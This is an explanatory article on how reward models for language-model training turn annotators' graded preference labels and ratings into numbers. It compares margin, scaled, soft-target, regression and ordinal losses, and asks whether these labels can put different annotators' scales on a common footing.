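# Preference-strength labels and rating margins: can they make annotators' reward scales comparable?

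## What is a preference-strength label, and why does a common scale matter?

A preference-strength label is any recorded judgement of how much better one AI response is than another, or of how good each response is. Examples are "significantly better" and a score of 72 out of 100. Companies collect these labels when they train language models, the systems behind chatbots, because much of what people want from a response, such as the right tone, a sensible length and tact, is easier to recognise than to write down as a rule. Several thousand people, known as annotators, may contribute to a single dataset, and developers usually train on all their judgements together.

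Training on all annotators' labels together raises the problem of a common scale, on which one unit means the same strength of preference for every annotator. On such a scale, two people who both tick "much better" would care equally, and a 20-point difference in ratings would mean the same thing whoever gave it. But people use response scales differently, and someone who often ticks "much better" may feel no more strongly than a colleague who rarely does. These differences are mostly a nuisance when annotators want the same things, but when they want opposite things, the differences can determine whose wishes the trained model follows.

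### From comparisons to a reward model

Most of these labels are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. The labels enter at the second step, but errors made there can grow at the third. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when developers push hard for high scores, even a small difference in score can change the model's behaviour a great deal.

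Take a prompt (the text a user types) such as "Should I lend my brother money?" and two responses to it. Response A is short and blunt, response B long and careful. An annotator reads both and picks one. In the simplest datasets that binary choice is all anyone records, and turning thousands of such choices into scores requires an assumption about how scores and choices relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

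P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The symbols r_A and r_B are the rewards, or scores, of responses A and B, and their difference is the reward gap. The logistic function σ converts the gap into the probability that the annotator picks A. If r_A is 3.1 and r_B is 2.0, the gap is 1.1 and the probability is about 75%. A gap of 2.2 raises it to 90%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. In training, the developer uses the formula in reverse, starting from the known choices and searching for the rewards that make them most probable.

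### What binary choices leave open

Adding 10 to both rewards in the example changes nothing observable. The gap is still 1.1, and the annotator still picks A three times in four. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) state in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pairwise data identify only differences in reward. A quantity is identified when, under the stated assumptions, no other value would fit the data equally well. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. It doesn't affect the choice between two responses, because it shifts both rewards equally.

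The unit is a bigger problem. Suppose an annotator's real preference for A over B has strength d, and haste, distraction and doubt add noise of size s to each choice. The chance of picking A is then σ(d/s). A preference of strength 2 with noise of 1 gives σ(2), or 88%, and so does a preference of strength 6 with noise of 3. No number of choices can therefore distinguish a mild preference expressed consistently from a strong one expressed erratically. In Halpern and colleagues' general model, a link function converts a reward gap into a probability, and they describe this function as encoding the noise in people's comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the link function in advance, so it measures each annotator's rewards in units of that annotator's own noise.

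Two annotators can care equally about getting the blunt answer but pick it at different rates. Suppose one works carefully and picks it 90% of the time, while the other is tired and picks it 75% of the time. Fitting their choices separately gives the first a reward gap of 2.2 and the second a gap of 1.1, so the careful annotator appears to care twice as much. An annotator who picks the same answer every time has no finite gap, because a larger gap always fits the record slightly better.

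For a single annotator, it is reasonable to treat consistency as a sign of preference strength, since people waver more over close calls. If an annotator picks the better response 90% of the time on one pair and 75% on another, and is equally attentive to both, the first preference is stronger. Comparing preferences between two annotators this way also requires assuming that both are equally noisy, and binary choices provide no way to check that assumption.

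### Two annotators who disagree

If Ana and Ben both prefer A, the unit hardly matters, because multiplying either person's rewards by any positive number still leaves A with the higher combined reward. But they could disagree about the loan, with Ana wanting the blunt answer and Ben the careful one.

| | Response A | Response B | Reward gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | −1 |
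| Sum | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Ben, scores multiplied by three | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| New sum | 6 | 7 | −1 |

The sum is higher for A on the original scores but higher for B after the multiplication, even though Ben's ordering is the same. Ben's choices could not show which version is right, because he would pick B 73% of the time with either a preference of strength 1 and noise of 1 or a preference of strength 3 and noise of 3.

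Developers rarely add up personal rewards like this. They usually pool everyone's choices and fit one reward model. Halpern and colleagues observe that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. Pooling has the same problem as adding up rewards. If Ana and Ben judge the pair equally often, Ana picks A 88% of the time and Ben 27%, so A takes about 57% of all the choices and ends with a reward gap of +0.30. A leads because Ana chooses more consistently, and its lead would be exactly the same if Ben cared three times as much and were three times as erratic.

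Halpern and colleagues set out a theorem that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, Bradley–Terry training on pooled comparisons ranks larger sets of responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule, is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. This ranking favors responses that many people find acceptable and ignores how strongly each person prefers one response to another.

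For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had participants talk with 21 language models and score the responses. In their census-matched American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of getting the highest score when it appeared among the opening responses. Some of that variation reflects different topics, since participants wrote their own prompts, but preferences also differed among people who wrote near-identical prompts.

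### How datasets record strength

Preference-strength labels have two main formats. In a graded comparison, the annotator chooses between two responses and marks how strongly they prefer the chosen one. With ratings, the annotator scores each response separately, and the difference between the scores serves as the measure of preference strength.

For Llama 2, a family of language models released in 2023, Meta asked annotators to grade their preferences on a four-level scale. Each annotator wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model, and marked the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Annotators could use the last label either because they hardly cared which response won or because they cared but couldn't tell which was better. As Meta's models improved over fourteen weekly batches, the share of "significantly better"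 labels fell and the share of "negligibly better/unsure" labels rose, because the two responses had become harder to tell apart. How often a strong label is used therefore depends on both the annotator and the pairs they see.

NVIDIA offers annotators seven options in its HelpSteer datasets. Six are graded, running from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (+3), and the seventh is for cases where neither response is valid. The scale has no zero. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) explain in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that they left out a tie option to stop annotators from staying neutral.

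Their guidelines also define each degree. "Much better" applies if, for instance, one response is correct and the other is not. "Slightly better" is for minor differences or "a matter of personal preference". Annotators who follow these rules report a kind of flaw in the response, which is easier to standardise than strength of feeling. But they must also use the weakest label on questions of taste, where they are most likely to disagree. Someone who intensely dislikes blunt answers should still tick "slightly better" if both answers are correct and follow the instructions.

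How the labels are processed afterwards matters as much. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements closest to one another, averaged them and rounded to a whole number. They discarded the 10% of tasks in which even those three differed by more than two points, and left a further 22% of samples out of training because their average rounded to zero. Annotators could not enter a zero, so judgements on opposite sides differ by at least two points. Kept judgements that include both sides can therefore pass the first filter only if they are all −1 or +1, and their average then rounds to zero. As a result, no pair on which the kept annotators took opposite sides is used in training. The procedure also drops the judgement of a lone strong dissenter. For example, it keeps only the last three of the judgements −3, 1, 2 and 3. Agreement, measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0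 is no better than chance, was 0.489 in the raw labels and 0.878 after all the filtering, so much of the final figure is a result of selection.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reused the options and the filtering on a dataset more than four times as large, covering general questions, science, programming and thirteen languages. MultiPref uses a simpler scale, on which annotators call a preference "clear" or "slight". According to *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses MultiPref in its experiments, each comparison has two labels from experts with a relevant graduate degree and two from ordinary crowdworkers. After very long responses are removed, about 26% of annotations are ties.

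PRISM participants gave ratings by placing a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. Kirk and colleagues chose this format partly because it lets people express intensity, which a bare choice cannot. They accept that it carries "less interpersonal comparability than ordinal preferences", meaning simple orderings. They use two measures of how well a model serves a population. One is the model's average rating, which combines slider positions from different people and so relies on a common scale. The other is the probability that the model ranks first, which needs only each person's own ordering.

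| Dataset | Label | Size | Who judged | Judgements per item | Information about each annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Four degrees | 1,418,091 comparisons | Vendors' annotators | One, by the prompt's writer | Nothing public |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Six degrees, or "neither valid" | 7,118 pairs after filtering | Scale AI's annotators | Three to five, of which three kept | Written justification |
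| HelpSteer3 | Six degrees, or "neither valid" | 40,476 pairs, ties included | Over 6,400 people from 77 countries or regions | Three to five, of which three kept | Written reasoning |
| MultiPref | "Clear" or "slight" | 10,461 pairs | 227 people | Four | Expert or crowdworker; time spent |
| PRISM | Slider, 1 to 100 | 68,371 rated responses | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | One | Pseudonymous ID and detailed profile |

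The last column matters because an analyst can correct for a person who says "much better" too readily only by knowing which labels that person gave. NVIDIA lists the contents of a HelpSteer3 sample as the prompt's details, two responses, an overall score and up to three individual preferences, each with its score and reasoning. Nothing in that list links one person's judgements across samples. PRISM does link them, with about 46 ratings per participant, and *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of models that adapt to individual users, used it because few datasets have the features such work needs. But PRISM's participants scored answers to their own prompts, so one person's scores may run high because they score generously or because they received better answers. MultiPref's 227 people gave roughly 184 labels each, and four people judged each item, so a record of who gave which label makes it more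 suitable for a correction than HelpSteer3 or PRISM.

In HelpSteer3, the pattern of labels differs between groups of annotators, although all of them chose from the same six phrases. Labels cluster around "better" in either direction in the general, science and programming parts, but near zero in the multilingual part. Different contractors supplied the annotators, and Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgements than Translated does. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts, which come from an older collection called ShareGPT, may be easier and produce smaller differences. Neither explanation fits every case. Scale AI's annotators also labelled HelpSteer2-Preference, where labels cluster near zero, and the HelpSteer3 programming prompts also come from ShareGPT, yet their labels cluster around "better". The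 published data are not enough to determine how much of the difference comes from the annotators.

### The hope behind the labels

The labels carry information about strength. Meta trained a helpfulness reward model only on which response annotators chose, not on how strongly they preferred it, and tested it on new judgements. The model matched the annotator's choice on 79.1% of the pairs labelled "significantly better", 66.9% of the "better" pairs, 59.8% of the "slightly better" pairs and 54.5% of the rest. In HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators also rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4, the averaged preference labels correlate at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. The comparisons also capture differences that the ratings miss, since annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. These results pool labels from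 many people, and they would look much the same if some annotators habitually chose stronger labels than others.

Developers who turn the labels into numbers for training hope, whether or not they say so, that the labels will show whose preference is stronger, which Ana and Ben's binary choices could not. Suppose Ana marks the blunt answer "slightly better" and Ben marks the careful one "significantly better". If those words mean the same strength of preference to both of them, Ben's preference is stronger, so his scores should be multiplied by the larger factor and the sum should favour B. The labels would then put both annotators' scores on a common scale.

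## How do reward-model losses turn the labels into numbers?

Reward models learn from numbers, so someone has to turn "slightly better" and "significantly better" into numbers first. This happens in the loss, a formula that measures how badly the model's scores fit a judgement. Training adjusts the model, batch after batch, so that the loss falls. When an annotator prefers response A to response B, the Bradley–Terry model gives

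loss = −log σ(r_A − r_B)

If the two rewards are equal, the model gives the annotator's choice a 50% chance and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response's reward is 2.2 higher, the chance rises to 90% and the loss falls to 0.11. Training on a pair pushes the gap wider, and the size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap equals the chance the model gives the other response, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently therefore have little influence on further training.

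The formula doesn't include the strength of a preference. According to Lambert, most developers discard the strength and keep only the choice, and there is no standard way to use it. A developer who wants to use it must decide where to put it in the formula and what number to assign to each label.

### A margin inside the loss

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, put the strength inside the logistic function. They subtracted a margin m from the reward gap, with a larger m for a stronger label:

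loss = −log σ(r_A − r_B − m)

At a reward gap of 1.1, the ordinary loss has a gradient of magnitude 0.25 with respect to the gap, and a margin of 3 raises this to 0.87. At a gap of 6, the magnitude is 0.002 without the margin and 0.05 with it. With the margin, training therefore keeps widening the gap on pairs labelled as strong preferences long after the model has ranked them correctly.

The developer picks the margins. If annotators rated the responses, Lambert suggests using the difference between the two ratings, so ratings of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3. But when Wang and colleagues turned rating differences into preferences in early experiments, they got comparatively weak Bradley–Terry models. They suspect that people who score responses one at a time aren't thinking about how the two compare.

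A margin of 3 looks like an instruction to make the reward gap 3, but it isn't one. Suppose many annotators judge the same pair, 80% prefer A and 20% prefer B, and everyone ticks the same label, so that the same margin applies on both sides. The average loss at a reward gap of d is

L(d) = −0.8 log σ(d − m) − 0.2 log σ(−d − m)

The best-fitting gap is the one at which the two groups push equally hard in opposite directions:

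0.8 σ(m − d) = 0.2 σ(m + d)

Write x for e^d and M for e^m. Then σ(m − d) = M/(M + x) and σ(m + d) = Mx/(Mx + 1), and the condition becomes a quadratic equation:

x² − 3Mx − 4 = 0, so d = log[(3M + √(9M² + 16)) / 2]

Without a margin, M is 1, x is 4 and the gap is log 4, or 1.39. At this gap, the Bradley–Terry model predicts an 80% preference for A. A margin of 1 gives a gap of 2.15, and a margin of 3 gives 4.10. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 4.10 would mean that 98% of annotators prefer A, although the true figure is still 80%.

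The best-fitting reward gap also depends on how annotators split. If 60% prefer A, a margin of 3 gives a gap of 2.32. If they split evenly, the gap is zero whatever the margin. If they all prefer A, no finite gap minimizes the loss, with or without a margin.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, interpret σ(d − m) as the probability that the difference an annotator feels is greater than the margin m, assuming that this difference is the reward gap d plus random noise. But an annotator who ticks "better" has felt a difference large enough for "better" and too small for "significantly better", and the margin loss includes only the lower limit. Khorasani and colleagues therefore treat margin losses as stand-ins, not as true probabilities of the labels. With margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a reward gap of zero, for example,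 the formula's values for the eight possible answers (four labels for each response) add up to 1.87, but true probabilities would add up to 1.

Khorasani and colleagues also show that the unit of a margin is ambiguous when choices are noisier on some prompts than on others. A margin of 2 could then mean two units of reward or two units of that prompt's noise. They derive a separate loss for each reading, and their model of how people choose gives no basis for preferring either.

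### What the margin did for Llama 2

Touvron and colleagues tested two tables of margins on their helpfulness reward model in 2023. The figures below show the percentage of new comparisons on which the model agreed with the annotator's choice.

| Margins, from strongest label to weakest | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
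| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small: 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large: 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

Margins improved accuracy most on pairs with the strongest label, by at most 1.6 points. On the closest pairs, the large margins did slightly worse than no margin. The average gain was about half a point, and tripling every margin changed the average by only 0.1. This test measures only whether the model picks the right response, so it gives almost no evidence about whether the margin for "significantly better" should be 1 or 3.

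The size of the margins had a much clearer effect on the scores themselves. With a margin, the model gave more extreme scores, which split into a high cluster and a low one, and large margins made the split more pronounced. Touvron and colleagues saw this as a reason to work on calibration, since the later reinforcement learning can be sensitive to the distribution of rewards. Before that step, they also "whitened" the final scores, which normally means giving them a standard average and spread. Whitening cancels any uniform stretching of the scores but leaves them in two clusters.

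Meta dropped the margin from the reward-model loss for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives "diminishing improvements after data scaling" as the reason. Meta still filtered out pairs with similar responses before training the reward model.

Strength labels from a machine also produce a small gain. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024), Qin, Feng and Yang asked GPT-4 to grade pairs from an existing dataset of human choices on a four-level scale much like Meta's. Training with those margins raised accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7% on the human choices and from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs that GPT-4 had graded. The reward gaps also spread out, which Qin and colleagues count as a sign of a better model, but a margin is designed to widen gaps and would do so even with badly chosen labels. They also propose a version that needs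 no strength labels and uses the model's own average gap in each batch as the margin. They report that this beats ordinary training too, so some of the benefit may come from having a margin at all rather than from the strength information in the labels.

### Multiplying the loss

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues moved the strength to the front of the formula:

loss = −m log σ(r_A − r_B)

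Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This has the same effect as putting three copies of each "much better" pair into the training data. In the 80/20 example the best-fitting gap stays at 1.39, because the same factor multiplies both sides and cancels out. The factor would matter if the two sides used different labels, since they would then have different weights. It also matters when a model cannot fit every pair, because the loss then favours fitting the pairs with strong labels.

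The method does not require the weights to be 1, 2 and 3. A developer could set the top weight to 10, and a "much better" label would then count ten times as much as a "slightly better" one.

Wang and colleagues compared the losses by training reward models on the same prompts and responses, starting from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher. They also trained a regression model to predict the annotators' helpfulness ratings and used it as an alternative starting point.

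| Loss | RewardBench, from the Llama model | RewardBench, from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss did better than the ordinary and margin losses from both starting points, and Wang and colleagues conclude that a reward model should take preference strength into account. The case for the margin is weaker. In the first column, the margin loss ties with the ordinary loss overall, but only because a higher score on safety (94.6 against 90.5) offsets lower scores on reasoning (94.8 against 97.9) and difficult chat questions (78.5 against 80.3). The regression model on its own, which used no comparisons, scored 93.0, slightly more than the best model in that column.

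They also tried the three losses in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The scaled version scored highest on two of three tests, but the differences were very small. On AlpacaEval, where the margin version scored highest, the ordinary, margin and scaled versions won 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0% of comparisons, with a standard error of about 1.7 points on each.

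In all these experiments, m comes from the rounded average of three annotators' judgements, so the value that enters the loss does not show whether one of them habitually chooses stronger labels than the others.

### Soft targets and ratings

A margin or a weight changes how hard training pushes on the gap. A soft target specifies how large the gap should be. The developer gives each label a probability p that A is the better response, and the loss becomes

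loss = −p log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) log σ(r_B − r_A)

For a single label, this loss is lowest when the model's probability equals p, so the target gap is log[p/(1 − p)]. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to Apple's language models and gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example probabilities for four levels of strength, which correspond to reward gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. The paper describes the assignment as arbitrary, but giving "significantly better" a probability of 0.95 means that 95 of 100 such preferences would go the same way, regardless of which annotator chose the label.

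Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, calculate the target from ratings:

p = σ(γ × difference in ratings)

The target reward gap is γ times the difference in ratings, where γ is the number of reward units that one rating point is worth. Kim and colleagues note that the ordinary loss amounts to setting the target probability p to 1 for every pair, which only an infinite gap can satisfy, and that this encourages a model to overfit. A finite target avoids this problem, but the target probability depends on γ. For a three-point difference in ratings, it is 82% when γ is 0.5 and 99.9% when γ is 2.2. Kim and colleagues chose γ by its accuracy on held-out pairs and used the same value for all raters.

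The models improved with soft targets. One with 7 billion parameters, trained with DPO, rose from 73.0 to 75.6 on RewardBench. The ratings for that model all came from GPT-4, so there were no differences in how people used the scale to reconcile. A separate experiment with human feedback scored each response by its net votes on Reddit. Each reader can cast at most one vote up or down, so readers can't differ in how widely they spread their ratings.

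Regression drops the comparison altogether. The model predicts the rating of each response, and the loss is the squared difference between prediction and rating:

loss = (r_A − rating of A)²

The best prediction under this loss is the average rating. If 80% of annotators give A a 4 and B a 2, and 20% do the reverse, the predictions are 3.6 and 2.4 and the reward gap is 1.2. Wang and colleagues describe such models as well calibrated, because their scores stay roughly within the original 0-to-4 scale and each value has a stated meaning, such as "perfectly helpful" for a 4. Their best Bradley–Terry model gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7. But the rating-based models are calibrated to the numbers annotators wrote down, so a generous rater raises the average, and a rater who uses the whole scale moves it further than one who stays near the middle.

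*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its reward model assigns a probability to each possible rating of a response and is trained on the probability that the preferred response gets the higher rating. An optional step labels each response "good", "normal" or "bad" and confines its rating to the matching part of the scale. Adding these labels had little effect on the average score across four benchmarks, which fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points for the three smaller models and rose by 0.7 for the largest.

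### Learned thresholds

All the tables so far came from developers. Afsharrad and colleagues object that such tables lack any model of how a person arrives at a label, and they propose to learn the numbers from the data using ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It treats the reward gap as a position on a line and uses thresholds to divide the line into segments, one for each label.

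Suppose the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" lie at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with mirror images below zero. The probability of a label is the chance that the reward gap plus logistic noise lands in its segment. For "better" this is

P(better) = σ(3 − d) − σ(1.5 − d)

With a reward gap of 2, the model assigns a probability of 27% to "much better", 35% to "better" and 20% to "slightly better". The remaining 18% covers a tie or a preference for the other response. These probabilities add up to 1, unlike the values from the margin formula. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the annotator's label, and training adjusts the thresholds along with the rewards.

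A weak label can now reduce the gap. The loss for "slightly better" is lowest at a gap of 1, halfway between its two thresholds, and rises again as the gap grows. Only "much better" has no upper limit, and its loss is exactly the margin loss with m = 3. The margin method in effect treats every label this way, with no upper limit on the gap.

The 80/20 pair shows how far the methods diverge. In the table below, both sides again use the same label. The margins and the rating differences are both 1, 2 and 3; the soft targets are 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95; and the ordinal thresholds are the same as in the example.

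| Method | Best gap, all tick "slightly better" | All tick "better" | All tick "much better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or scaled loss | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Margin | 2.15 | 3.11 | 4.10 |
| Soft target | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.21 |
| Regression on ratings | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.65 | 1.70 | 4.10 |

The annotators' judgements are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the loss and its table of numbers. The meaning of a reward gap of 2 therefore depends on both.

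Afsharrad and colleagues also test an all-threshold loss, which doesn't model probabilities. It adds a penalty for every threshold that the reward gap is on the wrong side of, so a prediction that misses by three levels gets a larger penalty than one that misses by one.

Afsharrad and colleagues prove that both losses have a flaw. If every training pair's gap already lies in the right segment, no finite set of rewards and thresholds is best, because multiplying them all by the same number above 1 keeps every gap in its segment and always lowers the loss. The loss falls because the noise stays the same size while the gaps and thresholds grow. For example, a gap of 1 between thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5 gives the correct label a probability of 24%. Doubling all three values raises the probability to 46%, and multiplying the original values by ten raises it to 99%.

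The theorem assumes a perfect fit. Contradictory labels on the same pair would stop the growth, because the loss on the labels that the model gets wrong would keep rising. But HelpSteer2 has one averaged label per pair, and a large model can fit most of those. In a training run on HelpSteer3, the thresholds did keep growing. Regularisation limits the growth by adding a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. Values of λ between 0.1 and 5 worked best, smaller ones made training unstable, and values above 10 constrained the thresholds too much. The size of the thresholds, and with it the unit of reward, therefore depends partly on λ, which has nothing to do with how strongly annotators feel.

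### How well the ordinal method works

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on HelpSteer2 and on HelpSteer3, and scored them on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a similar test with subtler differences between responses. Their best version uses the probability loss with symmetric thresholds, so "much better" lies as far above zero for one response as below zero for the other. The next table compares its percentage scores with those of the best of the three methods that use a fixed table of numbers.

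| Dataset and base model | RM-Bench, ordinal | RM-Bench, best fixed table | RewardBench, ordinal | RewardBench, best fixed table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 65.1 | 65.7 (margin) | 84.3 | 80.2 (margin) |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 64.7 | 63.0 (scaled) | 77.9 | 80.0 (scaled) |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 63.7 | 62.7 (soft) | 76.8 | 80.7 (soft) |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 67.6 | 67.3 (scaled) | 80.7 | 80.5 (soft) |
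| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 60.1 | 62.0 (margin) | 74.9 | 75.6 (scaled) |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 61.5 | 60.9 (margin) | 76.4 | 73.0 (scaled) |

The ordinal method wins seven of the twelve comparisons: three of four with Llama, three of four with Zephyr and one of four with Mistral. Averaged over all twelve, it leads the margin and scaled losses by about two points each and soft targets by about four. No fixed table is reliably second best, so a developer who didn't know in advance which table suited the model might reasonably prefer the ordinal method. The all-threshold loss had the top score in only one of the twelve settings. The ordinal method's lead is not secure, though, because every run used the same random seed and the noise tests described below produced swings of up to four points with no obvious cause.

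On RewardBench, the ordinal model trained from Llama on HelpSteer2 made 282 errors, against 433 for a model trained on the choices alone. When the models preferred the wrong response, the average reward gap was 0.50 for the ordinal model and 3.83 for the other. Afsharrad and colleagues read this as an 87% drop in the severity of errors. But the penalty on thresholds keeps the ordinal model's rewards small, and nothing similar restrains the other model's, so the two gaps may represent equally serious errors. Comparing them would require dividing each by its own model's typical reward gap.

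The ordinal model can also predict the label. When trained on HelpSteer3, it predicted the exact level for about 55% of held-out pairs and came within one level for about 85%. On HelpSteer2's 448 test pairs, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to models already trained with the fixed tables. The best of these models reached only 16.1% and 48.7%, which they take as evidence that rewards and thresholds must be learned together.

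A simpler baseline is to answer "zero" for every pair. Based on the label frequencies that Wang and colleagues report for HelpSteer2, this would be exactly right for about 22% of pairs and within one level for about 55%. The ordinal model comfortably beats this baseline, but the models with thresholds added afterwards do not.

The 9,125 pairs in this experiment evidently include those with an average of zero, which Wang and colleagues had left out of training. These zeros are a problem because each comes from annotators who disagreed about which response was better, but ordinal regression treats it as one person's judgment that the responses are about equally good.

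### Were the label-noise tests about annotators?

Afsharrad and colleagues also added noise to the HelpSteer2 labels in 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training pairs. When they replaced those labels with random ones, RewardBench accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.4%, 75.7%, 72.2% and finally 53.2%, which is close to guessing. When they instead moved the labels by one level, which they call systematic shift noise, accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% and was highest when every label was moved. They conclude that the learned thresholds absorb systematic biases, such as those of annotators who overstate or understate their preferences.

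The test does not support that conclusion. Each damaged label moved up or down one level with equal probability, independently of the others. The procedure did not use annotator identities, so the shift could not differ between annotators, and over many pairs the steps up and down largely cancel. An annotator who overstates preferences, however, shifts labels in the same direction every time, turning "slightly better" into "better".

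The shift also left the direction of preferences almost intact. A label of +1 became 0 or +2 but never −1, and only ties could turn into a preference. RewardBench counts only whether the model ranks two responses correctly, so it would detect little of this damage regardless of the thresholds. A test of scale use would have to give each simulated annotator a fixed habit, such as always choosing one level too high, and check whose preferences the model followed on pairs where annotators disagreed.

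### One table for everyone

None of these formulas includes a term for the annotator. The margin, the weight and the soft probability depend only on the label, and γ and the learned thresholds are the same for the whole dataset. If Ana ticks "much better" when she feels a difference of at least 1.5, and Ben only when he feels a difference of at least 3, their ticks enter the loss as the same number. Learning the thresholds does not change this, because it replaces the developer's guess with the thresholds that best fit everybody's labels together, which may not match Ana's or Ben's.

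Khorasani and colleagues learn a scale that varies by prompt. A small network takes the prompt and returns a number between ½ and 2, and the loss divides the difference between the reward gap and the margin by that number. Combined with a correction for response length, the method beat ordinary DPO in 68% and 65% of comparisons on two sets of HelpSteer3 prompts, as judged by another reward model. However, two annotators who read the same prompt still get the same scale, and the default margins are 1, 2 and 3 for everyone.

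*ResponseRank* avoids a shared table by using only the order of strengths within a group of comparisons, such as all those made by one annotator. If three of Ana's choices run from strong to weak, the method trains their reward gaps to fall in that order, and it never compares her labels with Ben's. To keep track of which response won, it places an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom of each ranking. When a group contains only one comparison, the loss reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. An annotator who ticks "much better" every time gains no extra influence, because identical labels contain no order. However, Ben's "significantly better" no longer counts as stronger than Ana's "slightly better", which is the comparison the labels were supposed to provide.

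## Do the labels fix one annotator's scale relative to another's?

Assigning a label the same number for every annotator is sound only if they all choose it at the same strength of preference. Giving each annotator their own thresholds, instead of using one set for the whole dataset, helps show whether this could ever be learned from the labels.

### A model with personal thresholds

Ana's utility for a response is a number for how good that response is to her, whereas the reward is the trained model's score. Write d for the difference between her utilities for responses A and B. When she compares the two, she perceives d plus logistic noise of size s. She picks A if the perceived difference is above zero, and she calls A "significantly better" if it is above her threshold t. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the only other label is "slightly better" and that her threshold for B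 lies the same distance below zero. Then

P(Ana picks A) = σ(d / s)

P(Ana calls A "significantly better") = σ((d − t) / s)

A scale with more labels has more thresholds, and each additional threshold adds a formula like the second one. Afsharrad and colleagues use the same model for ordinal regression, except that they fix the noise at 1 and give every annotator the same thresholds.

Now multiply Ana's utilities, noise and threshold by three:

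3d / 3s = d / s and (3d − 3t) / 3s = (d − t) / s

Both probabilities stay the same, and any other positive constant would cancel too. Someone who felt everything three times as strongly, wavered three times as much and needed a difference three times as large to tick "significantly better" would produce exactly Ana's labels. More judgements wouldn't help, because the constant cancels for every label on every pair. Each annotator's scale therefore has one multiplier that the labels don't determine. With 1,000 annotators, an analyst can take Ana's scale as the unit, but the other 999 multipliers are still unknown.

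This problem differs from the runaway thresholds that Afsharrad and colleagues had to restrain. The label probabilities changed in their case because the noise stayed fixed, but they stay the same when the noise grows too.

Labels do add information to binary choices. Suppose Ana judges the same kind of pair many times, picks A 88% of the time and calls it "significantly better" 27% of the time. The log-odds of a probability p, log[p/(1 − p)], undo the logistic function, so the log-odds of picking A give d/s = 2 and those of the strong label give (d − t)/s = −1. Subtracting the second from the first gives t/s = 3, and dividing d/s by t/s gives d/t = 2/3. Ana's preference is two-thirds of what it takes for her to say "significantly better", and this ratio doesn't depend on how noisy she is.

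An analyst could use this to tell tiredness from indifference. Suppose Ana picks A only 73% of the time in the evening. If her noise has doubled and her preference hasn't changed, she will call A "significantly better" 38% of the time and B "significantly better" 8% of the time. If her preference has halved and her noise hasn't changed, she will do so 12% and 2% of the time. Her binary choices would be the same in both cases, but the labels can distinguish them, provided that her threshold is the same in the evening as in the morning.

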